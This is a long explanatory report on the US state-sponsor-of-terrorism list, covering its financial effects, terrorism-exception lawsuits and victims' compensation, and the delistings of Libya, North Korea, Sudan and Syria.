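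The letter is limited as evidence because it argued for removal, named no bank, and gave no count of refused payments or abandoned projects. Alpert also concluded that the listing made banks unwilling to support business with Syria, but quoted the letter in support, so the two sources are not independent. The Congressional Research Service said only that the designation might be deterring investment. Banks also had other reasons for caution. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, had not begun a full evaluation of Syria since 2006.

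Official institutions were less cautious than commercial banks. Syria's central bank reactivated its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in March 2026, five months before the United States removed Syria from the list. This suggests that the listing did not rule out financial ties, and that much of the remaining obstacle was commercial banks' own view of the risk.

In an older case, Cuba's diplomatic mission in Washington suspended most consular services in early 2014 because M&T Bank was closing its accounts and the mission could not find another bank. M&T was giving up its business with foreign missions in general, so its decision is weak evidence about the list's effects. The time Cuba took to find a replacement is better evidence. Stonegate, a small Florida bank, took the account in May 2015, the month Cuba left the list. But US-Cuban relations had also been improving since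 December 2014, and Cuba was under an embargo throughout, so the case cannot show how much of the problem came from the listing.

Over-compliance makes a listing harsher than the law requires and the penalty difficult to control. The Treasury can permit a transaction, but it does not normally order a bank to carry one out. Willkie (2026), a law firm, reported that the Treasury updated its guidance in August 2026 to confirm that American banks could establish relationships with Syrian ones. The American banks' decisions depend on whether they expect to make money and believe the policy will last.

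### Countries under other sanctions

Removal from the list would change much less for Cuba, Iran and North Korea, the three countries still on it, than it did for Syria. All three governments are under other sanctions programmes, so the Treasury's wide exception to the criminal ban does not cover them. Americans who want to do business with them have to satisfy the rules of those programmes, which would stay in force if the Secretary rescinded the designations.

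On the day it announced Syria's removal, the Treasury also added numerous Iran-related names to its sanctions list and issued a new determination covering Iran's aviation, shipping and technology sectors, among others. It used executive orders that do not depend on the terrorism list. Even the tax penalty would still apply to Iran and North Korea if they were taken off the list, because section 901(j) also denies the credit for countries with which the United States has no diplomatic relations.

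When the United States took Cuba off the list in 2015, the trade embargo remained, and exporters still needed permission to send most American goods there. Relisting Cuba in 2021 restored the visa rules that come with listing and gave banks another reason to avoid the country, but most trade between the United States and Cuba had been illegal throughout.

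## How designation exposes a state to lawsuits in US courts

Officials can relax nearly all the trade, aid and financial penalties that follow designation, but they have less control over lawsuits, because victims bring them and judges decide them.

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 governs all lawsuits against foreign states in US state and federal courts, according to a Federal Judicial Center guide for judges (2018). Under the Act, a foreign state is immune unless an exception applies. For example, an American supplier can generally sue a foreign government over an unpaid bill because the Act has an exception for commercial activity. Until 1996, no exception covered a government that had tortured an American in its own prisons or paid for a bombing in a third country.

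### From the 1996 amendment to section 1605A

Congress created the terrorism exception in April 1996 to let American victims sue listed governments, as Elsea explained in *Lawsuits Against State Supporters of Terrorism* (2008). Tying the exception to the list let the Secretary of State decide which governments Americans could sue, and it protected allies from these suits.

The 1996 amendment removed immunity but did not clearly give victims a right to damages from the foreign state. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in Cicippio-Puleo v. Iran that Congress had created no such right. Victims then had to rely on the laws of individual American states, so relatives of people killed in the same attack could receive different awards depending on where they lived.

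In January 2008, Congress replaced the 1996 provision with section 1605A. The new section gave victims a federal right to sue and allowed punitive damages as well as compensation, as the Justice Department (2019) explained in a Supreme Court brief.

### Who can sue, and for what

The U.S. Code's *Terrorism exception to the jurisdictional immunity of a foreign state* covers claims for money damages over personal injury or death caused by torture, extrajudicial killing, aircraft sabotage, hostage taking, or "material support or resources" for one of these acts. An official, employee or agent of the state must have committed the act or provided the support while acting in that role.

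Material support is the broadest of these grounds. Its definition comes from criminal law and includes money, weapons, training, lodging and safe houses. Victims can therefore sue a listed government for sheltering the group that attacked them, if they can show that the shelter contributed to the attack.

Either the claimant or the victim must have been a US national, a member of the US armed forces, or an employee or contractor of the US government acting within the scope of the job. Most people whom a listed government harms, such as a Syrian shopkeeper tortured by Assad's police, therefore cannot use the exception. If the act took place in the accused state, the claimant must also give that state a reasonable chance to arbitrate.

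### The listing test and the dates for Syria

The state must have been on the terrorism list when the act occurred, or have been put on it as a result of the act. It must also still be on the list when the victim files the claim, or have been on it within the previous six months. Leaving the list does not end a claim the victim has already filed.

The law also allows a suit over the act that got a state listed, because it covers states designated "as a result" of that act. North Korea was off the list when it imprisoned Otto Warmbier, an American student who died in June 2017, days after returning home in a coma. The United States relisted North Korea that November, partly because of its treatment of him. His parents sued in 2018, and a federal judge awarded the family about $501 million.

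Syria left the list on 24 August 2026, so the time for new claims runs out on about 24 February 2027. Miller & Chevalier, which represents victims, had calculated 22 February, but that assumed removal as soon as the 45-day notice ended. Cleary Trade Watch's *U.S. Government Removes Syria from List of State Sponsors of Terrorism* (2026) also gave victims six months to sue over acts from the period when Syria was listed. The rules work like this:

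| Act | Claim filed | Does the listing test allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian officials tortured an American in 2019 | 15 January 2027 | Yes. Syria was on the list in 2019 and within six months of the filing |
| The same torture | 15 March 2027 | No. The six months have ended |
| Syrian officials killed an American in October 2026 | 15 January 2027 | No, unless the Secretary has relisted Syria because of the killing |
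| Syria allegedly supported Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 | July 2024 | Yes. The victims filed while Syria was listed |

The last example is a real case. The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish civil rights group, is suing Syria, Iran and North Korea on behalf of 130 US citizens whom the attackers killed or injured, and of victims' relatives, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US delisting Syria as sponsor of terror deals 'heavy blow' to victims*.

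Victims also have to file within ten years of when their claim arose. By February 2027 that period will have ended for most acts before February 2017, which include much of the worst violence of the Syrian civil war. This limit has mattered little when the accused state did not appear in court, because the appeals court in Washington decided in 2019 that judges should not apply it on their own initiative. The new Syrian government, however, could send lawyers to invoke it.

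### Suing a state that is not on the list

Families of people killed on 11 September 2001 wanted to sue Saudi Arabia, which has never been on the list. Congress responded with the *Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act* (2016), which added section 1605B, under which a state can be sued without being listed. President Barack Obama vetoed the bill, but Congress overrode the veto on 28 September 2016.

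Section 1605B applies only if the act of terrorism and the resulting death, injury or property damage happened in the United States, although the foreign state's own wrongful act can have happened anywhere. The family of an American killed in Beirut could not use it. The section also excludes omissions and "mere negligence", so a government that only failed to stop a terrorist group would stay immune, as would a state that only left a dangerous AI project alone.

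The executive branch has more control over these cases than over those under section 1605A. If the Secretary of State certifies that the United States is holding good-faith talks with the foreign state about the claims, a court may pause the case for up to 180 days. If the Attorney General asks for an extension and the Secretary repeats the certification, the court must grant it.

Saudi Arabia, which is not on the list, denies involvement in the September 11 attacks and has fought the victims' families' lawsuit in court. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the case in August 2025, almost nine years after Congress passed the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act. Most cases against listed states move much faster because the accused government never appears in court.

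### From filing to judgment

A claimant must first deliver the court papers to a government that may have no relations with the United States. The U.S. Code's *Jurisdictional Immunities of Foreign States* (2024) lists the permitted methods, the last of which is delivery through diplomatic channels if mailing the papers to the foreign ministry fails. The state then has 60 days to respond.

Listed states have largely not appeared in court to contest liability, although some have appeared later to protect their property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Justice for United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Act* (2025). When a state does not defend itself, the court can issue a default judgment against it. Claimants must still present evidence that satisfies the judge, and they often rely on terrorism experts and former officials.

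*Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation Is Blocking Its Recovery* (Balouziyeh and Lister, 2026) calls suing a designated state "litigation on easy mode". Balouziyeh is a lawyer whose clients include sovereign states, and the phrase understates the work needed to connect a government's money to a particular bomb. But when a state doesn't appear in court, nobody cross-examines the claimants' witnesses, so a finding in a default judgment deserves less confidence than one that a state has contested.

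The awards are large partly because relatives can claim damages for their own grief, called solatium. Judges in Washington often start from amounts one of them used in 2006: $8 million for the spouse of someone who was killed, $5 million for each parent and $2.5 million for each sibling. At those amounts, the family of a victim with a spouse, two living parents and two siblings would receive $23 million for grief, in addition to any damages for lost earnings and punitive damages.

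Punitive damages can far exceed compensatory damages. In 2019 a judge ordered Syria to pay $302.5 million for killing Marie Colvin, an American war correspondent, in Homs in 2012. About $300 million of that was punitive.

Victims of al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania won about $10.2 billion, including about $4.3 billion in punitive damages, from Sudan, which had sheltered the group. In Opati v. Sudan (2020), Sudan argued to the Supreme Court that Congress had not clearly allowed punitive damages for attacks before 2008. The Court unanimously rejected this argument because Congress had expressly let victims of earlier attacks sue under the section it added in 2008, which allowed punitive damages.

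The ruling left open whether some foreign relatives of embassy staff could also receive punitive damages. A court can hear their claims if the person killed or injured worked for the US government. But the federal right to damages covers only Americans, US service members, US government employees and contractors, and their legal representatives, so the relatives had to sue under other law.

### The search for assets

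A foreign state's property has its own immunity, so winning a judgment does not by itself let a victim collect. Creditors can generally take a state's property in the United States only if the state uses it for commercial activity there. They cannot take embassies, and the law gives special protection to the reserves of foreign central banks.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 also let terrorism victims collect compensatory damages from assets that the US government had frozen under sanctions. As a result, a president might no longer have those assets to offer in negotiations.

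Bank Markazi v. Peterson (2016) was a dispute over about $1.75 billion in bonds that Iran's central bank held through an account in New York. More than 1,000 victims of attacks linked to Iran, including the 1983 bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut, were trying to collect the money. In 2012 Congress passed a law that made the bonds available to the victims in that case, which the law identified by docket number. The bank argued that Congress had taken over the judge's job by deciding a pending lawsuit.

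The Supreme Court ruled six to two for the victims. It held that Congress could change the law for a pending case, even just one, and leave the judge to apply it. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that Congress had effectively chosen the winner. The trial court in *Peterson v. Islamic Republic of Iran* set up a fund for the victims, and its trustee has made substantial payments.

In Rubin v. Iran (2018), Americans injured in a 1997 suicide bombing in Jerusalem tried to collect a $71.5 million judgment against Iran by seizing ancient Persian clay tablets that Iran had lent to the University of Chicago. They relied on section 1610(g), a 2008 provision that lets victims reach the property of a state's companies even when those companies are legally separate from the government. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that this provision removes only the obstacle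 of separate ownership. The victims still needed another rule that removed the tablets' immunity, and they had not found one.

The Congressional Research Service says many judgments remain unpaid because these states have few assets in the United States that victims can seize. The threat of seizure worsens this shortage by giving a state with judgments against it good reason to keep its money elsewhere. Judgments from the federal court in Washington last 12 years, but Balouziyeh and Lister note that victims can renew them indefinitely, so a state cannot count on them expiring.

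### The victims' fund

Congress created the United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Fund in 2015 to pay part of what victims could not collect. To qualify, a person generally needs a final judgment from a federal court under the terrorism exception, although Americans held hostage in Tehran from 1979 to 1981 can qualify without one. The fund recognises claims of up to $20 million per person or $35 million per family and does not cover punitive damages. In each round, it pays everyone in a group the same percentage of their eligible claims.

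In January 2026 the Justice Department announced $2.825 billion for nearly 22,000 victims, the largest distribution so far, bringing the total since 2017 to over $10 billion. But in 2025 the official who runs the fund had reported that about $102.2 billion would remain unpaid after the previous round. Courts have awarded considerably more than the fund's totals, which exclude punitive damages and anything above its caps.

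Since 2019 the law has required the fund to give half of each regular distribution to victims of the September 11 attacks and half to everyone else. The September 11 group has much larger claims, so each of its members receives a smaller percentage. Graue, Mears and Milner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks*, calculated the difference:

| | September 11 claimants | Other claimants |
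|---|---|---|
| Eligible claims | $86.3 billion | $26.9 billion |
| Share awarded so far | 7.4% | 15.1% |
| Paid in 2026 on a $1 million claim | $16,000 | $52,000 |

The three economists project that if funding continues at its average rate so far, September 11 claimants will have received less than 15 per cent of their claims when the fund closes in 2039. The actual share may be lower, because the projection assumes no new claimants join. The economists worked unpaid for three September 11 widows who want Congress to change the formula, but they took their figures from public data.

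Very little of the money comes from the states that lost in court. Congress appropriated $6.68 billion of the $10.4 billion distributed, including a first deposit of about $1 billion that matched part of BNP Paribas's payment for breaking sanctions. Most of the rest came from other companies and people who broke US law. Another likely source is a tobacco company's settlement. Law360's *DC Circ. Says Feds' $629M Settlement Belongs In Terror Fund* reported that the appeals court in Washington ordered the government to deposit $629 million from it, in a case involving two victims of attacks in Lebanon.

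The state still owes its debt after the United States pays a victim. The United States takes over the part of the claim it has paid and can try to recover that amount from the state. The law requires the President to pursue these claims in appropriate ways, such as during talks on restoring normal relations.

### Objections to the lawsuits, and replies

Presidents of both parties have objected that the lawsuits interfere with foreign policy. In December 2007 George W. Bush blocked the defence bill that contained section 1605A because it could have exposed Iraq, by then an American partner, to old claims against Saddam Hussein's government. Congress added a power to exempt Iraq, and Bush used it on the day the law took effect. In his memorandum, which the U.S. Code reproduces, Bush warned of at least several billion dollars in new liability and of lawsuits tying up money for reconstruction.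 Obama objected to section 1605B partly because other countries might remove American immunity in return.

Defenders can reply that Congress also has a role in foreign policy and that section 1605A applies only to governments the executive branch has listed. In a 2020 law on claims against Sudan, Congress found that such suits serve national security by deterring support for terrorism. But the evidence for deterrence is weak. Iran has faced these lawsuits for three decades and is still on the list, and a government that never expects to pay a judgment has little reason to change course because of one.

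Claims can also outlast the government responsible for the acts, so Syrians who suffered under Assad may have to pay for his crimes against Americans. Balouziyeh and Lister counted more than $31 billion in judgments against Syria since 2011 and at least 186 pending cases. They put Syria's total possible liability at $100 billion to $150 billion but did not explain the calculation. The existing judgments alone exceed Syria's annual economic output, which they put at about $21 billion in 2014.

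These debts could keep investors away even though Syria has left the terrorism list. Aryeh Portnoy, a lawyer for victims, told The Jerusalem Post in August 2026 that it was unclear how Syria's new business partners would be protected from people trying to collect judgments. Colvin's family has warned American companies that their assets in Syria could be seized, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Slain reporter's family warns US companies their Syria assets could be seized*. A bank or builder would have to take that risk seriously, whether or not a court eventually allowed the seizure.

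Victims can use the threat to new business as leverage. Kaplan (2026), in *Victims of Iranian-sponsored terror asking Trump to demand restitution*, reported that a coalition wanted Iran to pay before recovering any frozen funds in a peace deal. Miller & Chevalier noted that a June 2026 memorandum with Iran committed the United States to ending all types of sanctions. If ending sanctions released Iran's frozen assets, victims would lose one of the few sources of money they can reach.

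Libya and Sudan both paid to settle claims, and Congress passed special Acts to restore their immunity. Balouziyeh and Lister used these settlements to argue that removing Syria from the list would help victims, because a government with a chance of normal relations has a reason to pay. But Libya and Sudan had unpaid claims to settle, so their examples also support letting victims sue. Two days after Syria's removal, The Jerusalem Post reported that it was still unclear whether Syria would have to pay anything.

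### International law and Canada's list

In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, held that a state keeps its sovereign immunity in another country's courts even when its forces are accused of serious crimes in war. The court noted that no other country's laws had a counterpart to the US terrorism exception. Customary international law depends on what states generally do and accept as law, and one country's statute is poor evidence of that.

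Iran challenged the US measures at the International Court of Justice in June 2016, two months after losing Bank Markazi v. Peterson, under a 1955 friendship treaty between the two countries. In 2019 the court decided that the treaty did not include the customary rules on immunity, so it could not rule on whether the terrorism exception broke those rules.

The International Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *Certain Iranian Assets (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* therefore dealt with narrower questions. The court found, by ten votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction over the treaty claims about Iran's central bank. The treaty protected companies, and the judges considered the bank's bond purchases part of its work as a central bank rather than a commercial activity. As a result, Iran got no ruling on the $1.75 billion, the largest sum in the dispute.

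Iran did win on the treatment of other Iranian companies. The judges accepted that compensating victims was a legitimate aim and that taking a liable defendant's assets was generally a suitable way to do it. But they found it unreasonable, and a breach of the treaty, that US law had let victims take the property of companies that could not take part in the original cases and did not appear to have been involved in the attacks. They ordered the United States to pay compensation (Sochacka, *Shaping the Immunity of Central Banks*, 2024) but left the two countries to negotiate the amount first. The United States had already announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2018, which limits the ruling's effect on later seizures.

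Canada adopted a similar exception in March 2012, the month after the judgment in the case between Germany and Italy. The Justice for Victims of Terrorism Act gave victims a right to sue, and an amendment to the State Immunity Act removed immunity from states on a new Canadian list. The cabinet can list a state if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the state has supported terrorism. Victims can sue over support given since 1 January 1985.

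Canada listed Iran and Syria in September 2012 and removed Syria in December 2025, leaving only Iran. Canada's law, unlike the US statutes, requires the foreign minister to review the list every two years and allows a listed state to apply for removal. The Canadian list also has a narrower purpose, because it removes immunity without triggering aid and trade penalties.

Canadian courts have used the law both to enforce foreign judgments and to decide new claims. In 2017 Ontario's highest court let American victims collect US terrorism judgments from Iranian property in Canada. Another Ontario court later awarded C$107 million to relatives of people killed when Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. Iran sued Canada at the International Court of Justice in June 2023. It relied on the customary rules of immunity, which the judges had been unable to apply in Iran's earlier case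 against the United States because that case was brought under a treaty.

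## What Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria gave for removal

Presidents used the six-month route to take Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria off the terrorism list, so they had to certify only each government's record and promises on terrorism. But the United States also asked for steps that the removal rules do not mention, including action against nuclear programmes and better relations with Israel.

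| State | Notice to Congress | Removal took effect | Main concessions | Did they concern terrorism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 12 May 2006 | 30 June 2006 | Lockerbie suspects and compensation, and an end to its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | The first two did |
| North Korea | 26 June 2008 | 11 October 2008 | A declaration of its nuclear activities, work to disable one nuclear site, and limited inspections | No |
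| Sudan | October 2020 | 14 December 2020 | $335 million for victims, and an agreement to normalise relations with Israel | The payment did |
| Syria | 8 July 2026 | 24 August 2026 | Operations against Islamic State and other armed groups | Yes |

### Libya

The United States put Libya on the first list in 1979. American officials accused Muammar Qaddafi's government of helping armed groups, including the Irish Republican Army and the Japanese Red Army, according to Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* The worst attack came in 1988, when a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, 189 of them Americans.

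In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the bombing. They demanded that Libya hand over the suspects, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and end all support for terrorism. The UN Security Council backed these demands in 1992 and 1993 with sanctions that banned flights to Libya, barred sales of arms and certain oil equipment to it, and froze some Libyan money abroad.

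Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, after the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law. The judges convicted one man and acquitted the other in January 2001.

The two governments left the compensation to private lawyers for the victims' families, and the result surprised them. Schwartz, in *Dealing with a “Rogue State”*, described the deal as a State Department lawyer who had worked on relations with Libya throughout. The court kept the settlement documents sealed, but according to press reports Libya would pay up to $10 million for each person killed, in three instalments:

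- $4 million when the UN lifted its sanctions
- $4 million when the United States lifted specified economic sanctions
- $2 million when the United States took Libya off the terrorism list

The money for the later instalments would return to Libya if the United States missed a deadline. Libya apparently expected this to make the families lobby for lifting sanctions. The families instead seem to have expected that Libya would hurry to meet American demands before they lost their reason to support it. The State Department told the families that the settlement would not affect its decisions. All but one of the 270 victims' estates accepted the terms.

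In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and put $2.7 billion into an escrow account. The Security Council lifted its sanctions the next month, with the United States abstaining. Libya had met the UN's demands on terrorism, but the United States kept its own sanctions in place because of Libya's pursuit of weapons of mass destruction, which the US representative said was now the most important concern.

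On 19 December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. American and British experts inspected the sites and removed some of the equipment from the country. The United States relaxed its sanctions as the work progressed, allowing most business with Libya in April 2004 and releasing frozen Libyan assets in September, when the disarmament was substantially complete.

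Libya stayed on the terrorism list for another 21 months. Schwartz thought the listing's symbolic weight helped explain the delay, because the President would have to vouch for a government that had killed many Americans and never shown remorse. There was also an unresolved allegation of terrorism. In 2004 an American activist pleaded guilty to sanctions offences and alleged that Libya had been directly involved in a 2003 plot to kill the Saudi crown prince. By May 2006 the Saudis had pardoned the accused conspirators, and both Saudi Arabia and Libya said the matter was resolved.

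President George W. Bush notified Congress on 12 May 2006 that he intended to remove Libya from the list. The United States and Libya restored full diplomatic relations on 31 May (Blanchard, *Libya*, 2008), a month before the removal took effect. In his justification to Congress, Bush cited Libya's cooperation on weapons as well as terrorism, and called the country "a useful model" for pressing Iran and North Korea to change. He was using removal from a terrorism list to reward disarmament, which the law allowed because he could also make the required certification about terrorism.

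### Libya's unpaid instalment and the 2008 settlement

Because of the delay, the United States missed the end-of-2004 deadline for the last Lockerbie payment. In June 2006 Libya announced that it no longer owed the $2 million per victim. The US government broadcaster VOA reported that American officials conceded Libya might be technically correct but pressed it to pay anyway.

Removing Libya from the list took away the US government's main remaining means of pressure, but victims' lawsuits filed while Libya was listed continued, including those over the 1986 bombing of a Berlin discotheque and the 1989 bombing of a French airliner. In January 2008 Congress also made it easier for victims to seize the assets of states they had sued. The Bush administration asked Congress to exempt Libya, and Libya proposed a single settlement of the outstanding cases, according to Fox News.

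The United States and Libya signed an agreement in August 2008. Libya had by then paid 268 Lockerbie families $8 million each and was still withholding the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Washington settles American suits against Libya*. On 31 October the Secretary of State certified that the United States had received $1.5 billion, enough to compensate the victims covered by the Libyan Claims Resolution Act (McCormack, 2008, *Implementation of the Libyan Claims Settlement Agreement*). The money also covered the withheld Lockerbie instalments. In return, the Act restored Libya's immunity from terrorism lawsuits.

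Libya made its last large payment more than two years after leaving the list. By then it was paying to end lawsuits and protect its assets, a more direct reason than the hope of a better reputation.

### North Korea

North Korea entered the list in January 1988, two months after the bombing of the South Korean airliner. For years before its removal, the State Department noted in its annual reports that North Korea was not known to have sponsored any terrorist attack since the bombing. The country had probably met the six-month condition repeatedly, but the United States kept it on the list.

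North Korea demanded that both the Clinton and Bush administrations remove it from the list, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its listing became part of the negotiations over its nuclear weapons, the six-party talks that began in 2003 with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

In October 2007, North Korea agreed to disable its plutonium facility at Yongbyon and declare its nuclear programmes. The United States agreed to lift some trade sanctions and move towards taking North Korea off the list. North Korea submitted its declaration on 26 June 2008, and Bush notified Congress the same day. *North Korea Off Terror List* (2008), a US government editorial, openly described the notice as given "in return" for the declaration.

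Bush added the condition that North Korea accept a system for checking its declaration. In July the administration reportedly proposed letting inspectors visit nearly any site in the country (Congressional Research Service, 2008). North Korea refused and stopped disabling Yongbyon. On 7 August, days before the 45-day notice period ended, a State Department spokesman said that the United States needed "a strong verification regime" before it would act (*Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*, Arms Control Today, 2008).

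The notice period ended without North Korea's removal. In October North Korea threatened to restart its facilities, and the two sides agreed on a weaker inspection system, limited to the sites North Korea had declared. The United States removed North Korea from the list on 11 October, 107 days after the notice to Congress.

The State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2018* attributed the removal to a thorough review that found North Korea had met the legal requirements. That may be accurate, but it does not explain why the timing followed the nuclear talks step by step. Japan had objected because North Korea had kidnapped Japanese citizens and not accounted for all of them. The demand to account for them was the one most closely related to terrorism, but the Bush administration increasingly treated it as unconnected with the list.

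The bargain soon failed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and tested a nuclear weapon in May. Asked about putting the country back on the list, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that would require recent evidence of support for terrorism. The United States had lifted a terrorism designation in exchange for nuclear concessions, so North Korea's breach of its nuclear promises was not a legal ground for restoring it. An AI host-state list would have the same weakness if governments could leave it by making concessions on trade or military bases. A host could then resume the dangerous work without breaking the promise that got it off the list, or keep its promise on AI and still face pressure for relisting over something else.

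### North Korea's relisting in 2017

Secretary of State Rex Tillerson signed North Korea's new designation on 17 November 2017. President Trump announced it on 20 November, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register a week later. In that notice, *Democratic People's Republic of Korea Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, Tillerson (2017) cited the three statutes and repeated the legal formula about support for terrorism, but did not name any incidents.

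The State Department gave its grounds for relisting North Korea in *Country Reports on Terrorism 2017* (2018), stating that the country had been implicated in assassinations on foreign soil. The best-known victim was the leader's half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, who died in February 2017 after two women smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. A political killing by secret agents fits the definition of terrorism in the annual-report law, so the relisting had a better legal basis than the notice alone suggested.

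But the State Department also linked the assassinations to North Korea's nuclear and missile tests, which are irrelevant to the legal standard for listing. Tillerson told reporters that the designation was part of an effort "to turn the pressure up", according to the Associated Press' *Tillerson says terrorism designation way to 'turn pressure up' on North Korea* (2017). The designation came nine months after the murder, which also suggests that the nuclear dispute influenced the timing.

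North Korea tested its most powerful missile up to that point on 29 November, nine days after Trump announced the relisting. Preparations must have begun before the announcement, so the test was probably not a response to it, but the relisting did not prevent the test.

### Sudan

The United States listed Sudan in August 1993 for sheltering armed groups. Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, had lived there since 1991. Sudan made him leave in May 1996, almost three years after the listing but only weeks after the UN Security Council imposed diplomatic sanctions. The Council acted because Sudan had not handed over suspects in an attempt to kill Egypt's president. The United States was also pressing Sudan directly about bin Laden, so the listing may have contributed, but it had not been enough by itself.

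In 1997 President Bill Clinton also imposed a trade embargo on Sudan. According to the Congressional Research Service, his order cited terrorism, slavery, the denial of religious freedom and efforts to destabilise Sudan's neighbours. The terrorism designation therefore became hard to separate from American demands on other issues.

Sudan's government began sharing intelligence on al-Qaeda with the United States around the time of the September 11 attacks. In its terrorism report for 2006, the State Department called Sudan a strong partner against terrorism, but it kept the country on the list for another 14 years. The main obstacle to removal was the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, where government forces and allied militias had killed large numbers of civilians.

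In late 2010 the Obama administration offered to remove Sudan from the list in 2011 if it let the south vote on independence and respected the result. The vote took place that January, and Sudan recognised South Sudan in July. But the United States kept Sudan on the list. Fighting had broken out in two Sudanese border regions, and Sudan had not met wider US conditions, including on Darfur. Even so, a Sudanese official could reasonably have concluded that one concession would only lead to a demand for another.

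Relations improved again in January 2017, when Obama began lifting the trade sanctions, citing less fighting, better access for aid workers and cooperation against terrorism. In November 2018 the State Department said it would consider removing Sudan from the list if the country met conditions including respect for human rights and religious freedom. Then in April 2019, after months of protests, the army overthrew Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled Sudan throughout its time on the list.

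Sudan's new transitional government inherited the debts of the old one. It agreed to pay $335 million to victims of the 1998 embassy bombings in Kenya and Tanzania, the 2000 attack on the warship USS Cole, and the 2008 murder of an American aid worker in Khartoum. This was a good price for Sudan, about 3 per cent of the $10.2 billion that courts had awarded for the embassy bombings alone, but it was still a large sum for a poor country in an economic crisis.

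On 19 October 2020 Trump announced that he would remove Sudan from the list once it had deposited the money. Four days later he announced that Sudan and Israel had agreed to normalise relations. Sudan's prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, had asked the United States that August to keep the two issues separate, arguing that a transitional government had no mandate to decide on Israel. Sudan could not have foreseen recognising Israel as a condition when the United States listed it in 1993.

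The removal took effect on 14 December 2020, but it did not restore Sudan's immunity for old claims. Sudan's payment stayed in escrow until Congress passed the Sudan Claims Resolution Act later that month. Congress still preserved the claims of September 11 victims and their families, as the Congressional Research Service noted. Sudan therefore still faced one of the largest groups of claimants in court after it had cooperated against terrorism for almost two decades, changed its government and paid a settlement.

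### Syria

Under Hafez al-Assad and then his son Bashar, Syria supported several groups on the US terrorism lists, including Hamas and the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and never met American demands.

In December 2024, a rebel offensive overthrew Bashar al-Assad. It was led by Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. The group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president. He and other former members of the group in the new government had renounced their ties to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, but the United States still listed the group as a terrorist organization and had to decide whether to believe them.

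When Trump met al-Sharaa in Saudi Arabia in May 2025, his requests mostly concerned terrorism. According to the White House, he asked Syria to expel foreign fighters, help prevent Islamic State from returning and take over the camps that held its captured members. He also asked Syria to recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords, which Sudan had joined.

Syria joined the US-led coalition against Islamic State that November and carried out operations with American forces. When Rubio announced the removal, he also credited Syria with disrupting al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and groups aligned with Iran. His stated reasons concerned terrorism and Syria's economic recovery, and he did not mention Israel. Of the four removals, Syria's was the most closely tied to the list's purpose.

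Trump notified Congress on 8 July 2026, according to *Trump rescinds Syria state sponsor of terrorism designation* (Holland, Jones and Pitas, 2026). A photograph in VOA's *Syria No Longer Designated State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026) shows him meeting al-Sharaa the same day at a NATO summit in Ankara.

Congress did not stop Syria's removal from the list. Some members had been asking for it, but they and others also wanted Syria to protect religious and ethnic minorities, deal with the foreign fighters still in the country, limit its military ties with Russia and avoid becoming a threat to Israel. The Congressional Research Service suggested that members might ask the administration for more information on these points. Congress had already required regular reports on Syria's treatment of minorities and its efforts against terrorism, among other subjects, when it repealed the Caesar Act in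 December 2025.

Syria's conduct changed because the Assads lost power. They had kept supporting armed groups through 45 years on the list. The listing may have had more influence on al-Sharaa, who badly wanted foreign investment. But Islamic State was attacking his government's forces, so his government might have cooperated against the group even without the prospect of removal.

### The dispute over what changed Libya

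Libya best supports the view that pressure can make a state stop sponsoring terrorism, because the same leader who had sponsored it gave it up. People who worked on the case disagree about which pressure made him stop.

Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to give up its weapons programmes. Cheney pointed out that Libya did so only days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Martin Indyk, who had led secret talks with Libya for the Clinton administration, replied that Libya had already offered in May 1999, almost four years before the invasion, to end the programmes.

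Later events weaken Indyk's evidence. Libya kept buying nuclear equipment after 1999, and in 2002 it tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Its offer may have been sincere, but it kept the option of building nuclear weapons. In October 2003, two months before the final agreement, the United States and its allies also seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the programme much harder to deny.

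Jentleson and Whytock concluded that American force mattered but was probably not the most important factor. They compared three periods of US policy, of which only the last succeeded. From 1981 to 1988 the Reagan administration used sanctions and air strikes and wanted Qaddafi gone, which gave him no reason to cooperate. From 1989 to 1998 the United States made narrower demands and won UN support for sanctions, but it refused to negotiate directly. Libya supported less terrorism but continued its weapons programmes. From 1999 to 2003 the United States combined pressure with talks and matched Libyan concessions with rewards.

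They put particular weight on repeated American and British assurances that the aim was to change Libya's policies, not its government. They also thought conditions inside Libya mattered. The economy had grown by less than 1 per cent a year from 1992 to 1998, Islamist groups were attacking the government, and officials who wanted foreign investment were gaining influence.

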